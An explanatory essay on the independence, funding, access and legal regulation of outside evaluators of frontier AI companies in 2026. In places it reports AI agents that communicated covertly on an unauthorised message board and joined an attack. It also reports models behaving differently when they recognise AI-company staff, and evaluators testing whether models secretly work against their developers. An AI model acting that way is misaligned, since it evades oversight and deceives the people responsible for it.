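OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three-person team initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

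METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Three people working for six days would each have had to read almost 3,900 items a day to cover everything, or about eight a minute over eight hours. They may have continued the work elsewhere, but they could hardly have read it all.

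They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and conceded in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. The scanner's judge had the same problem, and here nobody had time to check a decent sample of the verdicts.

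Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, treats these limits as a reason to distrust the review. The limits are real, but the review still added a good deal to what the public knew, even though a few outsiders did it in a few days with some unreliable assistants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist cited by Antena 3, said the behaviour of a thousand communicating agents showed that the incident was much more serious than OpenAI had first acknowledged.

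### Who pays the evaluators

Most of the best-known evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work. In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months.

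METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and bill model use. Free model use has monetary value, but an evaluator cannot easily use it for anything except evaluations.

Vals AI is a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks to measure how well models do industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Its investors will expect it to find paying customers, and model developers are among the companies with the most to spend on testing.

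Accenture, a consultancy many times larger than either, became Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator, with staff working inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

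One contract probably won't make a firm of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic. The joint business group is a bigger problem, because a damaging report about Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic said that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Donations avoid these conflicts but bring others. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. The attacks don't show that anybody's results are wrong, but donors influence which questions an evaluator has the money to study, and METR concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI.

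That leaves out much of what troubles ordinary users. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of existential risk has pushed aside existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. These evaluators are also unlikely to notice a chatbot that treats some customers unfairly.

### What Anthropic lets outsiders see

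In early 2026 METR tried out deeper access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. The companies let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence, according to METR (2026). Each company received a private report. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over its public report.

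METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) says that this access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats needed in earlier projects. METR also prefers assessing a whole company regularly to assessing one model at release, which fits Hobbhahn's point about timing.

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the three levels into which Anthropic sorts its evaluators:

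| Level | What the evaluator receives | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, for example the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Needs no prior approval |
| Highest, so far only METR | Access like an employee's | Needs no prior approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

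Critics had attacked the idea a month earlier, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first proposed it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to redact in its first proposal had "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected commercial and political motives to decide what the company redacted.

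METR's right to comment on redactions partly addresses this. If Anthropic removed a finding in bad faith, it would risk a public complaint from the evaluator it had praised. But the right does not help with information that METR never sees.

Chiodo also worried that auditors with a badge and a desk would become friends with employees. They go to staff drinks on Fridays, he said, and then find it hard to criticise the company. But he insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both points seem right, and together they imply that evaluators should talk to staff freely but not stay for years. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work in large teams and rotate.

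Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison against Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. He has seen this pattern in large audits, where two people find real faults in the areas they have time to reach. METR cannot easily send more people, because six are already over 12% of its full-time staff, and sending six to each of four companies would take about half.

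In August, Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported on tests that gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. An evaluator who works from a company laptop might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, and more staff would not solve this problem. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer do so, and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem.

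### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post about the dismissal. He wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it said so only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

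Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that employees would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different explanation on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what their open letter described. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

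Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy but means nobody can check the alleged breach. The three have published their side without the documents that might confirm it. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules on sensitive information were unclear to someone whose job was to pass such information to an outside investigator.

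The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. CNBC quotes a post in which Balesni said former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who has seen three colleagues leave may well give a visiting evaluator shorter answers.

Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but six weeks later METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI invited inside.

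### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced the four firms on 16 November. By then California had sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general had called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems, including source code, training data and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needed.

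The terms differ a good deal between assessors. The table combines ITPro's description of the work with the limits Mother Jones reports.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
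| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Described only in general terms; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand |

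In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of that promise. She said only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches them.

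That last rule is a problem because an employee with a safety concern would have to tell her employer that she had spoken to an evaluator, only weeks after two people said they had lost their jobs over such contact. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that they have a process for getting its statement on things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

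In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's decision to invite credible partners when nobody had forced it to. But he calls the programme a retreat from Altman's promise, because OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a later, weaker commitment to the White House.

Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment. That may do more good than another critical report, but if Goodfire later judged the same models, it would partly be judging its own work. The term "assessor" covers both improving models and judging them, so a reader of the announcement could easily miss the difference.

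### California decides who is an auditor

California was the first US state to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws, which Mondaq summarises, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without being on it. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A certificate that an insurer requests for its own reassurance would probably fall outside this definition, and much of METR's research might too.

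Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

If the person who ran testing at the claims chatbot's maker left in March 2029 to join an audit firm, the firm could not put her on the chatbot's audit until March 2030. The rule on earlier work would probably also stop a firm from designing a company's safeguards and then approving them, the conflict Desai raised about independent assessments. But the 12-month bar, as Mondaq describes it, covers only movement from the company to the auditor, so an auditor could still audit a company while hoping for a job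 there.

The laws also apparently allow the audited company to pay its auditor. Licensed accountants, who are ordinarily paid by the firms they audit, automatically count as meeting some of the independence requirements.

Each audit report must state its scope, its limitations, any faults and how to repair them. The auditor must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If the state confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The record-keeping rule could be the most valuable one in a case like the hidden line in the invoice, because the audit item would stay linked to its evidence and an investigator could check years later whether anyone had tested uploaded documents.

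SB 813 lets auditors that show expertise in AI risks become Independent Verification Organizations, a voluntary status above registration. They must then report each year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. The state must let these organisations reuse earlier audits, such as those against ISO/IEC 42001, where the requirements are substantially similar. This saves money, but it could limit a new certificate to the earlier audit's scope.

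The law gives companies a reason to pay for such an audit. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. But it could hurt the company's defense if the report had listed the fault that caused the harm and the company had ignored it. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a less thorough audit.

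On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines up by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also convened national experts and set a 16 November 2026 deadline for recommendations on whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies and whether a government-verified "kill switch" is feasible.

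CNBC reports that Anthropic backed both bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Supporting the bills was easy for the companies, since the laws do not make them buy anything. Still, OpenAI has also endorsed the idea of such organisations in federal law, and a company that wanted no scrutiny at all could have opposed the bills.

### Duties on the developers

Other governments have put duties on the companies that make the models, ranging from a binding law to an unenforceable promise.

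| Instrument | Whom it covers | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent audits of compliance, with published summaries | Law, from 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | The AI companies that signed it on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | Law, duties since August 2025 |
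| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Adequate access, information and time for qualified outside evaluators | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the Act |

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, before most of the summer's incidents became public. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the bill was endorsed by AVERI, an institute founded in January 2026 by a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to unpublished information. Under the Illinois law, however, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law would not cover the small firm that sells the claims chatbot.

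The one-page accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Desai points out that developers could keep this promise through assessments of very different rigour. An assessment by Accenture under contract with Anthropic, or by METR using its own money, could satisfy it.

The EU has the most explicit rules on adversarial testing. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers can do the testing themselves, but the code of practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators adequate time, among other things. Six days for 1,200 agents seems too short to meet that standard.

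A federal US law could replace some of this variety. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would use verification organisations like California's. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed the model and helped draft the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government licensing, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

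### Shopping for a verdict

Freedman's worry echoes Zeltser's comparison with credit ratings, where bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears AI audits will repeat that mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Shopping can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 70% chance of failing any one careful audit, and each audit samples different attacks, so that the results are independent. A company that commissions one audit has a 30% chance of a pass. If it quietly commissions four and publishes the best, its chance of having at least one pass to show is:

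1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The effect grows over time, because auditors who give unfavourable reports lose work to lenient ones. California's ten-year rule would at least keep the three unfavourable reports in the auditors' files. A stronger rule would require the company to disclose every audit it had commissioned, including any it ended early because the first results looked bad.

The comparison fits certificates better than it fits METR's work. METR doesn't issue a grade that a customer could compare with another evaluator's, and OpenAI could hardly have hired three rival evaluators to investigate the same attack and then published the most favorable report. The pressure on an evaluator like METR comes mostly from wanting to be invited back.

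Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor bills, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying as a result. She did not name the evaluators and was promoting her own legislation, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised much the same question with CNBC about auditors who publish something unflattering.

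Siegel-Singh's remedy is for companies and governments to pay into a common pool that pays the evaluators. Anthropic also favours this. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, for instance, an administrator would have $30 million to hire and assign evaluators. An evaluator who wrote a harsh report on one developer would get the same fee and could get another assignment the next year. The pool would resemble the crash-test institute that American car insurers fund.

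If developers sat on the pool's board, they could quietly stop renewing the strictest evaluators. A government that disliked talk of AI risk could do the same if it controlled the pool. Setting the levy in law and assigning evaluators by lot would make this harder.

Pooled money would not solve the problem of access, so even well-funded evaluators could still be careful about what they write. METR takes no fee, so it already has most of the financial independence that a pool would provide. Yet it could examine the Hugging Face attack only for as long as OpenAI gave it access, and its latest assessment at OpenAI is narrower than the one it proposed.

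In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want each company to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. If a company then expelled one group after a harsh report, the others would witness it. A legal right of access would protect evaluators more, because the company could not expel them.

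### What a legal duty buys

A legal duty would also stop a company from dropping its outside evaluators when public attention fades. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent what she calls performative testing, which companies do to reassure the public without wanting to find problems.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns of the opposite effect. He and his colleagues concluded that an organisation is more likely to do the minimum when it arranges an assessment to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. For example, an engineer who would show an invited tester the part of the system that worries him may show her only what the legal form mentions when the test is required by law.

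The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. The center warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

New York's law on hiring tools is weak evidence about frontier models, and the two warnings conflict less than they seem to. The problem in New York was the scope of the duty, and a legislature can write a wider one. Illinois, for example, could require an auditor to attack the complete system, including uploaded documents, and to publish what it was unable to examine. It would be much harder for a law to specify what a curious tester would look for next, and no law can make a company's engineers mention a forgotten test server.

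The guidelines from O'Shaughnessy's group call for audits to include experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and to pay attention to the incentives inside AI companies. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit work that none of its members understand. Few organisations could assemble such a team for one frontier company in 2026, let alone for every company that the Illinois law will cover in 2028.
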